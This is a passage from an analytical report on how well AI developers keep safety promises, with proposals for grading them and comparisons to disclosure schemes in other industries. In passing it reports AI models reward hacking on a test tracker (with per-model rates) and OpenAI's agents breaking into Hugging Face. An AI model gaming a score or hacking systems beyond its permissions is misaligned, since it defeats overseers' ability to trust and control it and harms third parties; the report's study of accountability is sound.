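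*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also scores companies, but on older promises. It uses a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

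OpenAI is therefore first in one ranking and second to Anthropic in the other. The rankings cover different dates and use different criteria. Wang and colleagues gave credit for keeping a fixed set of promises from 2023, while the institute's reviewers also considered matters such as military contracts, lawsuits and plans for superhuman AI, which the 2023 promises either omit or address vaguely. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for security if they found no public evidence of the protection it had promised, so a company with a zero may still have protected its weights.

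AI Lab Watch, the site that criticized xAI's limit on lying, rates how well companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. But its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its ratings therefore predate Anthropic's change of policy and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and a visitor who doesn't check the date could think they are current.

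| Design | What it judges | Would a broken promise lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Practices in six domains | Perhaps slightly |
| SaferAI | The text of safety frameworks | No, since the text stays the same |
| Alaga and colleagues | Safety frameworks, on seven criteria | Only if graders treat it as evidence about the framework |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Promises made in Seoul | Yes |
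| White House study | Promises made in 2023 | Yes, for those promises |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Not since September 2025 |

### Good practice and kept promises

The institute mostly grades safety practices. In the risk assessment domain, for example, it says the focus is on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". This is sensible for judging which developer is safest, but the grade doesn't show which developer keeps its promises, because a company that makes few promises can keep them all despite poor practices, and one with excellent practices can still break a promise.

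A company can even get credit for signing a promise that it went on to break, which seems odd. Four of the nine companies have no safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute says they got some credit in that domain because they had signed relevant commitments. Two of the four, Mistral and Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

A separate promise-keeping grade would avoid this. The graders would list every checkable promise that fell due in the past year and mark each one "kept", "kept late", "broken" or "can't tell". Three of OpenAI's promises show what the marking involves:

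| Promise | When it fell due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have at least two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | Late October 2026 | OpenAI appointed the second, Paul Christiano, on 9 September | Kept |
| Review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year | April 2026 | The text had not changed by September, and OpenAI may or may not have reviewed it | Can't tell |
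| Update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level | When a model reached that level | OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity before updating the text | Broken, unless OpenAI can show otherwise |

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the promise about directors as a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. The other two appear in a critical review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring. The coalition also says that OpenAI announced in August it would update the framework and took steps to slow its training in the meantime. A grader should record this too, since it affects how serious the lapse was.

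Campaigners have already tried something similar with the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its duties under the restructuring agreement a year after it was signed. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for its board "but not the intent", because nearly all its nonprofit directors still sit on the company's board as well. That is a reasonable criticism of the arrangement, but OpenAI had promised two separate directors and appointed them about seven weeks before the deadline. Marking a company down for keeping a weak promise gives it less reason to keep the next one, so the weakness should count towards the grade for practice instead.

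A simple scale could turn the marks into a letter:

- **A:** the company kept every promise that fell due.
- **B:** it kept them all, but some were late.
- **C:** it broke a promise and has since put this right.
- **D:** it has one confirmed breach that it hasn't put right.
- **F:** it has several, or one that involves a safeguard against severe harm.
- **No grade:** it made too few checkable promises to judge.

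The last category prevents a company from earning an A by promising nothing. A reader would see two letters side by side, such as "Practice C, Promises D", and could ask about the second without understanding the first.

Adding promise-keeping to the index as a seventh domain, averaged with the others, would be a mistake. If Anthropic got an F in that domain, its total would fall from 2.66 to 2.28, a C. OpenAI's would fall from 2.28 to 1.95, a C-, if it got an F. The worst possible record of keeping promises would lower each company's grade by only one step, and readers couldn't tell that drop from an ordinary decline in the company's practices.

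### Capping the total

Another option is to keep a single grade but cap it at, say, a D+ for any company with an unresolved breach, however good the rest of its work is. Anthropic would fall three steps, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each fall two. Readers would easily notice drops that large and understand the reason for them.

No developer has scored above a C+ in the last two editions, so a cap at B would have affected no one. A cap at D+ would affect only the top three, because the other six are already at or below it. No cap could lower the grade of xAI, whose breaches are among the clearest on record, because it already has an F. The institute would therefore need to print the breach next to the letter as well, for example "F, one open breach".

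With a cap, a company that expects to break a promise could also get a better grade by having no framework. If OpenAI withdrew its framework and got an F in that domain, its total would fall to between 1.83 and 1.90, which is still a C-, but if it kept the framework and had one unresolved breach, it would be capped at D+. Applying the same cap to companies that have no framework or no checkable promises would fix this. It would not lower any current grade, since the four companies without frameworks all have a D- or an F.

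The cap should apply only to breaches confirmed by the same standard as for breach notices. A missed deadline would count, but a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would only add a note to the grade. This limits the cap's usefulness, because most of the important cases so far are disputed. But if an unproven accusation could lower a company's grade by two or three steps, the institute would have to act as a court, and companies would have good reason to reject its grades.

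The cap should end when the company does what it promised or an independent body confirms that it has repaired the damage. xAI's grade would have been capped from 10 May to 20 August 2025 for its missed deadline, and the institute published its Summer 2025 edition in July, while the framework was still missing. If xAI had been late in September instead, the lapse could have begun and ended between two editions. The institute should therefore update the cap on its website as cases open and close, without waiting for the next edition. OpenAI's C in the Summer 2026 edition, for example, rests on evidence up to 3 June, before its models broke into Hugging Face, and it was still the company's latest grade months afterwards.

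Neither the cap nor the promise-keeping grade would reflect Anthropic's open withdrawal of a promise in February, because withdrawing a promise openly isn't breaking it. To show such changes, an index needs to print a count, taken from the change log, of the promises each company has weakened and strengthened. Anthropic's count would have appeared beside a frameworks grade that had just gone up, and readers would have asked why.

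### Whether the grades reward disclosure

A company that publishes a lot gives reviewers more to praise. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and it counts answering its survey as one of the indicators. Removing the information sharing domain gives a rough test of how much this matters. Over the other five domains, Anthropic averages about 2.5, OpenAI about 2.2, Google DeepMind about 1.8 and Meta about 1.3, so the order at the top stays the same. The test is incomplete because reviewers depend on disclosure in the other domains too.

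Disclosure can also count against a company. When reviewers looked at how the less open developers treat whistleblowers, some found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. This reasoning may favor a company that reports nothing over one that publishes its own incidents.

Tests of the models themselves can rank companies differently from the index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, which covers 17 tests of how models behave when they act on their own. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, although the index puts Google DeepMind far ahead of xAI. Two other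 Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. A single letter can't show that a company's models came first on one test and near the bottom on another. These tests don't show whether a company kept its promises either, unless it had promised a particular result.

### Who does the grading

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some of them are outspoken critics of the industry. David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the grades. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed. Encode's Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI could easily raise this connection as an objection, though it doesn't show that Revanur graded the company unfairly.

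One reviewer can change a company's rank. If one of seven reviewers gave OpenAI an F in every domain while the others gave it a C, its total would fall by 0.29, which is more than its lead over Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but because individual grades are confidential, the institute can't easily prove that nobody did. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without names, and show whether any company's letter would change if the reviewers who graded highest and lowest were left out. Reviewers could also abstain from grading companies that their organizations are in dispute with.

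Excluding everyone with a connection to the developers would leave few experts. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. It developed new tests with Nvidia, whose open model came last at resisting hidden instructions, so partners don't seem to get favourable treatment. Readers should still know about such ties when they see the ranking.

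Printing the evidence beside each score makes bias easier to detect. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gives OpenAI a zero on explaining how it acquires training data. Directly below the score, the report prints the passage from OpenAI's documents that the scorers relied on, so anyone who thinks the zero is unfair can argue about that passage. The institute also publishes its evidence, but readers can't trace a domain's letter grade back to particular facts because each reviewer weighed the facts differently.

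### Whether everyone fails

Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and the best two got a D+. If nearly everyone fails, customers can't use the grade to choose a supplier, and a company may decide that it can't get a better grade. The total scores still separate the companies, ranging from 0.33 to 2.66, with the top three well above the rest. Grading on a curve would spread the letters out further, but it would give the leading company an A for being ahead of weak competitors. The public would reasonably take an A to mean that the company is safe, but the reviewers don't believe that any of the companies are safe.

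Low marks are a bigger problem for showing breaches, because a broken promise can't lower a grade that is already at the bottom. This is another reason to grade promise-keeping separately from practice. Mistral may not be able to raise its practice grade quickly, but within months it could publish the framework it promised in Seoul, which would raise its promise-keeping grade at once.

### Relying on companies' own accounts

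The Future of Life Institute can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Companies can also stop answering its survey. xAI returned the survey for the previous edition but not for the Summer 2026 one, and its grade for information sharing fell from a C to a D. The institute doesn't say how much of that drop was due to the missing survey.

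An auditor with access to internal records would be the best solution, but the institute could improve its survey sooner. It already publishes companies' answers in full. It could also ask each company to list every commitment in its safety framework that came due since the last edition, and to state whether it kept each one. For developers covered by California's SB 53, a false answer could break the law. If a company declined to answer, the institute could print "declined to say" in place of its promise-keeping grade.

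## What happened when other industries' failures were made easy to see

Governments and watchdogs have tried versions of three of the four devices elsewhere. A corporate climate target resembles a tripwire commitment because it pairs a number with a date. Restaurant hygiene cards, colour ratings for factories and rankings of national governments all resemble a safety index. A listed company that announces its accounts will be late is issuing a breach notice about itself. None of these examples quite matches a change log, but the climate targets show what can happen without one.

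### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked what became of 1,041 companies' promises to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own answers to a yearly survey by CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate data. They included only long-term targets that covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

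| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies whose result reached the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before reaching it, while still answering CDP's survey. Some of these companies had switched to a more ambitious target with a later date. But among all the companies with disappeared targets whose results the researchers could work out from published emissions, 63% would have missed. If that share holds for all 320, about 200 more companies missed their targets, and the true failure rate was about 28%. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain them.

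Companies seldom announced that they had missed their targets. Sustainability reports could be found for 78 of the 88 that missed. In those reports, 26 companies acknowledged the miss, and only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. Twelve companies that met their targets issued one, and all twelve got coverage.

The media covered misses by three of the 16 companies that had admitted them in plain words (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) and by none of the other 72. Jiang and colleagues searched for headlines with words like "fail" and "behind", so they may have overlooked stories with milder headlines. Still, they found no case in which a journalist had uncovered a miss that the company hadn't already admitted.

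To look for penalties, the researchers then measured share prices over the three days around CDP's release of the results to investors, each company's own report and any media coverage. They also compared shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage and environmental ratings for companies that had missed their targets and companies that had met them, before and after the results came out. None of these showed a significant penalty. In further tests, they found one exception, which was that the ratings firm MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

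When companies announced the targets years earlier, they received better ratings and more favourable coverage, though their share prices did not rise. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target with almost no risk of being penalised for missing it.

The study can't show that nobody cares about broken climate promises. The action cycle broke at the noticing step, so the study barely tested the later steps and provides little evidence of how people respond to failures they do hear about. With only 88 failures, it could also have missed a modest penalty.

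Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose missed targets made headlines, offer the best hint of what publicity might do. From the day before the news article to ten days after it, their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases prove little, since other news can move a share price over that many days. If the effect is real, Jiang and colleagues point out, the public may end up punishing companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

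Disclosure laws didn't obviously help. In countries that require companies to publish environmental information, 34% of the targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may report success more loosely. In either case, a company can be required to publish its emissions without being required to report what happened to its targets.

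An AI developer can drop a promise by leaving it out of the next version of its framework, as xAI did with its limit on lying. People rarely complain about promises they have forgotten, so a watchdog that waits for complaints will miss most of these cases. A watchdog should instead keep a calendar of every promise and its due date, and publish an entry on each date even if the company has published nothing.

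### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, starting in January 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, saw this as an unusually good opportunity to test the effect of disclosure. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

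The researchers combined every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with the sales tax records of about 13,500 restaurants. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the score itself. Where restaurants had to display the cards, scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors marked.

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant in the sample took in about $260,000 a year, so the gap between an A and a C was worth roughly $17,000 a year. Most of that gap came from gains at A restaurants, since C restaurants lost very little.

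An A was also easy to get. Inspectors started from 100 and took off two points for a dirty toilet, three for signs of cockroaches and five for food at the wrong temperature. A restaurant with a score of 88 and a dirty toilet could get an A by cleaning the toilet. AI developers have much less incentive to keep a promise when doing so means delaying a major release.

Some cities in the county adopted the rule later, and until they did, restaurants could choose whether to display the card. The revenue gain from an A was smaller there, at 3.3%, and revenue didn't differ clearly between grades. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners assumed a restaurant without a card hadn't been inspected yet, so a restaurant could safely hide a B. Similarly, when an AI safety report is missing, readers can't tell whether the company is late, has something to hide or never ran the tests, unless somebody publishes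 that the report is overdue.

Scores rose partly because inspectors marked more leniently. After the cards were introduced, far more restaurants than expected scored exactly 90, most plausibly because inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. Inspectors come under pressure because grades affect restaurants' income. The Transparency Policy Project also reports evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. It cites research by Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

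Where the customer sees the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to restaurants with higher scores. Yelp then added an alert that appeared only on the pages of the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The alert used the same low-score threshold as the first comparison, so much of the extra effect probably came from the presentation. Both percentages measure intentions to buy rather than actual purchases.

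### Whether the grades made anyone safer

The most famous finding about the Los Angeles cards is that they cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Jin and Leslie reached it by comparing admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and admissions for food-related illnesses with those for other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials and commentators cited the finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

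The original study's finding has not held up well. That study covered only 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study's data began, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, whether or not a county had introduced restaurant grades. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

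They also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as though those counties had introduced the cards in 1998. None had, but the method still produced an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used these counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

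In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene outside the county too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should also have started in Los Angeles and spread slowly, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. But the supposed effect appeared across the region within the first quarter of 1998.

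The critics' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for both the timing and the geography, and Jin and Leslie have conceded that results from the corrected model are more trustworthy. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against them. The Los Angeles cards are therefore still good evidence that a grade can change where customers spend their money, though not that it makes the product safer.

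This also affects the action cycle, the theory behind the devices. Fung, Graham and Weil, who developed it, treat restaurant grading as the model of good disclosure, and Ho and colleagues say that this judgment rests entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The cycle is still a useful description of how disclosure might work, but its best-known example of disclosure achieving its purpose has lost support.

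Other report cards have been less effective even at changing behaviour. Among the studies that Ho and colleagues review, one found that nursing home grades had a minimal effect on which home patients chose. Grades for schools affected local house prices, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated from year to year. Heart surgery report cards did net harm because of how hospitals selected their patients. A developer could respond to an index similarly, by choosing tests its models are likely to pass.

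### Colour ratings for Indonesian factories

People who live beside a polluting factory usually can't leave as easily as diners can choose another restaurant. Indonesia's PROPER scheme, launched in June 1995, shows that disclosure can still work. It published colour ratings for factories, with blue or green for those that complied with pollution rules and red or black for those that didn't.

Compliance among the companies in the pilot rose from 35% to 51% in less than two years, according to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*. More than a quarter of the companies rated red or black in December 1995 had reached blue or green by the following September. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as new equipment that the factories would have bought anyway.

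García López, Sterner and Afsah provide a stronger test in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, using measurements from individual plants and comparing participants with a control group. They estimate that two standard measures of water pollution fell by about 32%. Factories responded immediately and made further cuts in the following months, and those with poor records responded most strongly.

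The 32% fall was in the concentration of pollution in wastewater, measured in milligrams per litre. A factory can lower its concentration by using more water, so the amount of pollution reaching the rivers may not have fallen by 32%. Even so, this is better evidence of a real change than the hospital figures from Los Angeles, because it comes from the factories themselves.

Why the factories responded is less clear. García, Afsah and Sterner (2008), in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs for Pollution Control?*, say that PROPER's only deterrents and incentives came from disclosure. The owners may have feared angry neighbours, worried buyers or closer attention from officials. Some managers may have learned from the rating how much their plant polluted, and improved their behaviour without anyone imposing a sanction.

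The worst-performing factories improved most, which is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a bad grade need not make a company give up. But a factory rated red knew which legal standard it had to meet to be rated blue. The AI Safety Index doesn't give a developer with an F a comparable standard to meet, though a separate grade for kept promises would.

PROPER also depended on somebody continuing to run it. It collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, and Indonesia revived it only in 2002. Voluntary watchdogs are at least as fragile. The founder of AI Lab Watch, for example, stopped updating it.

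### Notices that accounts will be late

American listed companies must publish quarterly and annual financial reports. A company that can't meet a deadline must file Form 12b-25 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, within one business day of the due date. It must explain the delay in reasonable detail and say whether it expects its results to differ significantly from those of a year earlier. In return, it gets 15 more days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one.

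Investors tend to treat the notice as bad news. The accounting researchers Eli Bartov and Yaniv Konchitchki reported in 2017 that share prices fell on average when companies announced such delays. The drop reflects more than a dislike of lateness. A company often files late because it has found an error in its books or fallen out with its auditor, so the notice also gives investors a reason to doubt its earlier figures.

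The same investors seem far less interested in a missed climate target. Jiang and colleagues contrast their results with research on earnings targets, where misses are associated with falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives, more dismissals and hostile coverage. Both kinds of target have a number and a date, but earnings directly affect the value of an investor's shares, and companies announce them on dates that analysts and journalists already know.

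The law also makes it hard for companies to avoid the notice or make it vague. Stock exchanges can remove a company that stays late for too long. In 2021 the regulator charged eight companies for not saying in their notices that they expected to correct earlier accounts, and each agreed to pay $25,000 or $50,000. The penalties were small, but the cases established that a vague excuse could itself break the rules.

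xAI had no such form to file when it missed its deadline in May 2025. A rule modelled on Form 12b-25 could require a developer to state, within one business day, which safety document is late, why, and when it will appear. It would be cheap to obey and would produce the frank admission that journalists needed in the climate study. Investors might still shrug, because a late safety framework tells them much less about future profits than late accounts do. They would have more reason to react if the delay exposed the company to a fine or kept a product off the market.

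### Ranking governments

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, and its last editions covered 190 economies. The Bank couldn't fine a government for ranking low, but many governments cared a great deal about their rank. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons drew on statistical comparisons, experiments and a study of India to argue that the index changed policy around the world.

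India's government made a higher rank a public goal, and the country climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Politicians could boast about a higher rank, officials could work towards it, and governments believed that foreign investors were watching. But the report measured India's rules only in Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms in those two cities could lift the whole country's rank even if businesses elsewhere saw no improvement.

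The index ended because its influence made it worth manipulating. In 2020 the Bank suspended publication after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Its review concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. In September 2021 a law firm hired by the Bank reported that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders, while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's former chief executive, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank then discontinued the report.

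A difference of seven places in a table of 190 seemed to matter enough for people to tamper with the data. If AI safety grades start to affect sales or regulation, developers will have similar reasons to pressure the graders, and any grader who depends on their money, data or goodwill will find it hard to resist. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. This matters little while the grades have few consequences, but it would make such pressure harder to detect.

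### What made a penalty possible

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each one held, and of how AI developers compare.

| Case | Reader sees the signal while choosing | Easy substitute | Regulator behind the signal | Duty to publish the failure | Reader feels the harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets | No | For investors | Rarely | No | Weakly | Almost no penalty |
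| Restaurant cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most cities | Yes | Revenue followed the grade |
| PROPER | Seldom | No | Yes | The government published it | Yes, for neighbours | Less concentrated pollution |
| Late accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in money | Share prices fell |
| Doing Business | Sometimes | For investors | No | The Bank published it | Weakly | Changes in policy, and gaming |
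| AI developers | Seldom | Partly | Partly | No | Seldom | |

Five cases can't separate the effects of five conditions, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But the table does show that neither consumer choice nor a regulator is essential. PROPER worked although people rarely had anything they could stop buying, and Doing Business changed policy without a regulator's backing. In the one case with almost no penalty, no one was required to publish the failure, and no one did so reliably. Regular publication may therefore be the condition to secure first.

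**Showing safety information when people choose.** People who open a chatbot don't see a safety grade beside the text box, but a company's purchasing staff compare suppliers and can ask for documents before signing. Developers sell many of their models through cloud catalogues, which could display safety information as Yelp displayed hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Microsoft's catalogue already lists Grok 4 Fast's rate of lying. An entry could also show whether the developer has an open breach notice.

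Individual users can switch between leading AI models quickly because many everyday tasks work about as well on one as on another. Switching takes more work for businesses that have built software around one developer's model. The larger obstacle is that no developer is a clearly good alternative. By the end of 1998, about 70% of Los Angeles restaurants scored above 90, so a diner who rejected a C could expect to find an A nearby. Among AI developers, the best grade is a C+. Customers can still reward the better companies, but the difference between a C+ and a C is a weak reason to switch.

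Los Angeles restaurant grades have a regulator behind them. A restaurant that scores below 60 in two consecutive inspections has to close, even if its customers would keep coming. Inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year. California can fine an AI developer for departing from its own framework, but it has no inspectors who routinely check for this. Private groups also publish the grades and breach notices for developers, while the attorney general decides which cases to bring. A breach notice could narrow the gap between publicity and enforcement by quoting the exact clause the company appears to have broken.

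**A legal duty to publish the failure.** Neither California nor the EU requires AI developers to publish such failures. Legislators could change this condition most directly, and the late-filing rule shows that the duty need not be burdensome. The climate study suggests that it should apply to every developer, because if only candid developers report their failures, only they will suffer for them.

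People feel the harm from food poisoning, which is unpleasant, familiar and quick to appear. A missing safeguard against biological weapons usually harms nobody, even if leaving it out was reckless. Users will notice if a model lies to them or leaks their data, so broken promises about honesty and privacy are more likely to drive them away.

Restaurants are also a misleading model because diners can protect themselves from a dirty kitchen by eating elsewhere. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because the developer skipped a safeguard is as exposed to a catastrophe as before, since the danger comes from what other people, or the model itself, might do. Switching is therefore closer to political protest than to self-protection, and most customers don't protest through their choice of software. AI developers resemble Indonesia's factories more than Los Angeles's restaurants, because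 the people at risk are mostly bystanders, who have to act through officials, campaigners, journalists or the company's own staff.

Fixed reporting dates, which companies already use for earnings, could help those audiences without a new grade or a new regulator. Jiang and colleagues propose them for emissions targets, so that journalists and investors know when to look. Frontier developers could agree on one day a year to report what happened to every safety promise due by then. A journalist could then compare all the reports in an afternoon, and a company that published nothing would stand out.

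## What followed when AI developers' breaches were made visible

Watchdogs, campaigners and journalists have been exposing AI developers' broken and weakened promises since early 2025, long enough to see how different audiences react. Most reactions were small. The two large ones followed events that nobody initially presented as broken promises. A military contract turned users against ChatGPT, and a hacking campaign by OpenAI's agents drew in state and federal investigators.

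### Press coverage of the index

The AI Safety Index gets regular press coverage, including outside the United States. After the December 2025 edition, reporters wrote mainly about the grades. The Independent led with the finding that most companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks, then gave the rankings. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, focused on the Ds and Fs for existential safety and named no promise that a company had broken. The Future of Life Institute had invited coverage of broken promises, since Cumming headed its press release with the gap between companies' practices and their public commitments.

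Some coverage of the July 2026 edition was more specific. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promise to pause development if their systems approached a danger threshold. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an item from the national programme *Here & Now*, also led with the weakened commitments. It said the companies had "quietly backed away", which is wrong about Anthropic, whose executives had publicly explained the change at length.

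Other outlets drew different stories from the same edition. In Paraguay, La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) reported that AI companies weren't meeting safety standards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) led with the reported use of Anthropic's technology in an attack on an Iranian girls' school. Weakened promises were the main story in two of these five items. Five items aren't a representative sample, but they show how easily a broken promise is overlooked in a report that covers 37 indicators.

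Even Axios left out the wording of the old pledges, the dates they changed and the names of the documents, all of which a change log entry would have included. Readers therefore had no easy way to check the claim.

Anthropic's pledge had received its most detailed coverage in February, when the company announced the change and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained it to TIME. Futurism reported that the company had promised to stop training, and refuse to deploy, any AI system without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported a board member's comparison of the old rule to tying oneself to the mast. A promise that simple is easy for journalists to explain when a company drops it. Anthropic's openness about the change also helped. When xAI removed its limit on lying four months later, it published no explanation, and no comparable coverage has surfaced. In the emissions-target study,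 journalists likewise reported only the failures that companies had admitted.

### What companies did after the institute graded them

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now answered it, when hardly any had wanted to at first. He is not a neutral judge, and he gave no example of a decision that had changed.

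The survey figures are less encouraging than he suggested. Five of the eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition and five of nine for the next one, so the share fell from 63% to 56%. Meta joined the respondents and xAI dropped out. In December the Future of Life Institute told Meta that completing the survey was one way to improve. Meta then completed it and rose from sixth place to fourth. The advice may well have influenced Meta, but answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so part of any improvement comes from completing it.

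xAI went the other way. It answered the survey, got a D, and didn't answer the next time. A company near the bottom may decide that helping the graders gains it nothing, though xAI hasn't given a reason. Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some indicators. It doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, which it promised in Seoul to publish.

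Whistleblowing policies offer the best evidence that the index changed what companies disclose. By the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had shared more details of theirs, and Anthropic had promised to publish a version soon. Tegmark told Kulp that Google's openness was an example of progress. The index's survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, so it at least gave both companies an occasion to disclose these details. OpenAI also published its policy, but that is weaker evidence because the pressure came from journalists, who had reported in 2024 on agreements that stopped departing staff from criticizing the company.

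The Future of Life Institute also counted the new safety frameworks from Meta and xAI as progress. But both companies had promised in Seoul to publish one, and xAI had missed its own deadline. In its July 2026 edition, the institute linked the latest new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

Comparing the advice in the two editions gives a rough test of whether companies made harder changes. All eight companies in both editions received at least one recommendation twice. Both times, the institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. The cut-off dates for evidence were less than seven months apart, so some of this work may have been under way. So far,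 companies seem willing to answer questions and disclose existing policies, but much less willing to accept stricter commitments. There is also no report that Anthropic has followed the institute's advice to restore its pause pledge.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A late safety report from Google led to legislators' most direct response so far to a broken AI safety promise. Most of the dates below come from TIME.

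| Date (2025) | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| 3 April | 9 | A Google product head says a report will follow once the model is no longer "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has broken its promises |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety |
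| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with test results |
| 29 August | 157 | British parliamentarians publish a letter of complaint |

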